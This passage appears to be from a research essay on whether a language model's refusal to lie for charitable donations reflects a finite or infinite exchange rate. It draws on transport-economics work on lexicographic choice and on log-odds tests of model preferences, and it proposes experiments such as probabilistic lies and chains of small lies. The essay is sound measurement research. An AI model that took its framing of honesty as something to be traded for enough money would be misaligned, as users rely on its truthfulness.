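The less a model cares about the size of the donation, the higher its limit. Model N's replies contain no information about its slope, so a researcher who prefers $440 million to $0.8 million can't defend the choice with these data. The researcher might reasonably use a slope estimated from trades the model does make, such as milder lies for money, but slopes can differ between goods. Without a slope, the replies show only that the exchange rate is above $100,000.

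The calculation does show that extra runs are more useful at larger dollar amounts. With a slope of 2, another 20 rejections at $100,000 would raise the limit to $1.9 million, while 20 rejections at $10 million would raise it to $82 million.

### Was the range too narrow?

Transport economists have studied this problem in people. In a survey where one trip is faster and the other cheaper, each question sets a price on the time saved. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) explain in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* that someone who sometimes pays for speed values time at between the highest price they accepted and the lowest they rejected. If someone always takes the faster trip, their choices give only a lower bound on that value, and if they always take the cheaper trip, their choices give only an upper bound.

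Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, asked whether lexicographic answers came from too narrow a range of offers. They used three online surveys of Norwegian travellers, with times and prices mostly set 25% above and below those of a person's usual trip. In one example, the faster trip saved six minutes and cost €0.46 more, or €4.60 an hour. Anyone who values an hour at €10 would take it, and would look lexicographic if every question offered a similar price.

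Depending on the survey and the part of it, 21% to 41% of respondents always chose the option that was best on one attribute. Killi and colleagues mainly blame strong preferences combined with a narrow range, and they have several kinds of evidence:

- Before making any choices, respondents rated the importance of the difference between the best and worst levels. In the survey of car commuters, 77% of the lexicographic answers came from people who had called the difference "very important", compared with 42% for other answers.
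- Commuters with higher incomes were more likely to choose always by travel time, as we would expect if they put a higher price on it.
- In each part of the commuter survey, 17% to 22% always took the faster trip, but only 8.3% did so in all three parts.

The importance ratings are only weak evidence of a high price, because someone with a strict rule about travel time would also call it very important. The link with income is better evidence, though richer people may also be more likely to follow such a rule. Killi and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would give different people different ranges, which their surveys didn't do. In one part, they narrowed the range from 25% to 10%, and the share who always took the faster trip fell slightly, to 17%. But the time and price differences shrank together, so the price of a minute stayed about the same, and the result is little help in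 judging whether the range was too narrow.

They also cite studies in which follow-up questions with larger compensation led more people to trade. This is the clearest kind of evidence, because a person who switches has shown that the earlier range was too narrow. A researcher could easily run this experiment on a language model by randomly assigning separate sessions to a top donation of $100,000 or $10 billion, with everything else the same. If Model N starts to accept at $50 million, View four was right about this wording. If it never accepts, the lower bound on its exchange rate rises, but the rate could still be either finite or infinite.

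### Reading the scores before the choice changes

With an open-weight model, a researcher can compute the exact log-odds of "yes" against "no" from the model's scores, even when "yes" is too rare to appear in a sample. The table shows three invented versions of Model N.

| Donation | Steady rise | Levelling off | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| $100 | −11 | −10 | −12 |
| $1,000 | −10 | −9 | −12 |
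| $10,000 | −9 | −8.5 | −12 |
| $100,000 | −8 | −8.25 | −12 |

All three versions would almost certainly reject 20 out of 20 offers at every amount. Log-odds of −8 mean about one acceptance in 3,000 runs, so a researcher who could only sample would need roughly 9,000 runs at $100,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. The scores distinguish the three versions immediately. If the steady rise continued, the model would switch at $10 trillion. If the steps in the middle column kept halving, the log-odds would level off at −8.

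Buchanan and Foster used log-odds to test continuity, the assumption that a gradual change in an option can't flip a preference without passing through indifference. They moved in small steps from a portfolio that a model liked less than a reference portfolio to one that it preferred to the reference. A path passed if the log-odds at the tested points included zero or values on both sides of it. With the main prompt, all twelve models passed on every path.

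This is good evidence that the models trade return against risk, but a model that never trades could not have failed the test. The test only uses paths with one end that the model ranks above the reference and one that it ranks below. Model N ranks every offer below telling the truth, so it has no such paths. A version for Model N would have to drop that condition and check whether the log-odds rise and whether the rise slows down.

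Buchanan and Foster found two failures in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to be almost indifferent to risk. On two of its 30 paths, the log-odds moved steadily in one direction but didn't cross zero at any of the points tested. Since the ends of each path were on opposite sides of zero, the log-odds presumably crossed it between the last point tested and the end. A researcher who had stopped at that last point would have seen a model that never traded.

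A steady rise towards "yes" as the donation grows is evidence against a strict lexicographic rule, which would ignore the size of the donation here. It also supplies the slope that the sampled replies lacked. But it doesn't establish a price, because that requires the log-odds to reach zero, and the tested range can't show that they would. A positive probability of "yes" is not by itself evidence of a price, because softmax gives every word a positive probability, including words that would break the model's firmest rule.

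The rise may also have nothing to do with the value of money. In the portfolio test, adding a third option that was worse than the other two should have left the log-odds between them unchanged. The average score corresponds to a shift of 2.7 units for Gemma 4 31B and 0.16 units for Llama 3.1 8B. A rise of 4 units over the tested donations would therefore be much more convincing in Llama than in Gemma. A useful control would keep the donation fixed and vary an irrelevant number in the prompt, such as a case number, from 10 to 100,000. If the log-odds rise just as much, the model is reacting to the digits.

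Flat log-odds are slightly ambiguous too, because models calculate with limited precision. When Buchanan and Foster trained their nearly risk-neutral model, their usual settings made the signal so small that 16-bit rounding erased it. In that format, scores between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125, so an effect of 0.03 per tenfold increase in the donation could be invisible over the whole range of donations. But a model with log-odds of −8 and a slope that small would reach indifference only after 267 more tenfold increases, so for practical purposes its rate would be infinite.

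The method can be used in fewer cases than sampling because it needs scores that OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces didn't provide. Buchanan and Foster had to estimate those models' preferences from repeated choices instead. The scores also describe an answer given immediately, without reasoning. When four open-weight models reasoned first, their choices became more decisive, and for Llama 3.1 8B the effect of a given difference in value on the log-odds grew almost fivefold. A slope measured without reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to the exchange rate of a model that reasons before it answers.

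### Offers too large to believe

Extending the range eventually produces sums that no one could pay. Ten trillion dollars is roughly a tenth of the world's yearly economic output. Hess and colleagues warn that overly large incentives make an experiment less realistic, which may itself affect the choices. A model could reject an enormous donation because the money seems unlikely to exist, or because a lie worth so much seems likely to be more harmful than the prompt indicates.

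Larger offers can fail to provide new evidence if the model doubts they will be paid. Suppose Model N treats promised donations up to $100,000 as certain, but assigns larger ones a probability of $100,000 divided by the amount promised. The expected donation is then $100,000 whether the prompt promises $1 million or $1 trillion. Each rejection above $100,000 would provide the same evidence, but the lower bound calculated from the promised amounts would keep rising.

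The researcher can get around this by making the lie smaller instead of the donation larger. One way is to offer a believable $100,000 donation in return for a 1% chance of having to lie. If the model weighs outcomes by their probability and values money in proportion to its amount, rejecting this offer implies a price above $10 million for lying with certainty. Rejecting the same donation for a 1 in 10,000 chance implies a price above $1 billion.

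An acceptance would be more informative still, since a model with a strict rule against lying would reject any chance of it, however small. But it wouldn't necessarily give a dollar price that anyone could pay. Suppose the value of money grows with its logarithm, so that each tenfold increase above $1 adds one unit and $100,000 is worth 5 units. If the model is indifferent about accepting a 1% chance of lying for $100,000, then a certain lie is as bad as 500 units are good, and the matching donation is 10⁵⁰⁰ dollars.

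The model might also treat very small chances as zero. Researchers can check this by varying the donation and the probability together. If the model accepts ten times the risk only for ten times the expected benefit, it is trading risk against benefit. If it accepts even $10 at 1 in 10,000 but rejects $100,000 at 1 in 1,000, it is more likely ignoring risks below a threshold and applying a fixed rule above it.

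The researcher could also start with a trivial lie, such as rounding 4.9 up to 5, and ask how much money would make the model accept a slightly more serious one. If the model accepts a believable sum at every step up to the original lie, and its preferences are transitive, the payments add up to a finite price for moving from the trivial lie to the original one. Transitivity could fail at many points in a long chain, however. In the portfolio test, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked only 86% of the scored sets of three options consistently, while the other eleven models each ranked at least 95% consistently.

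The step from no lie to the smallest lie is the most important one, and its exchange rate may differ from the rest. A model could accept money to tell a more serious lie when it is already going to lie, but refuse any amount to lie when it could be honest. Its exchange rates between lies and money would then be finite and measurable for every step except the first.
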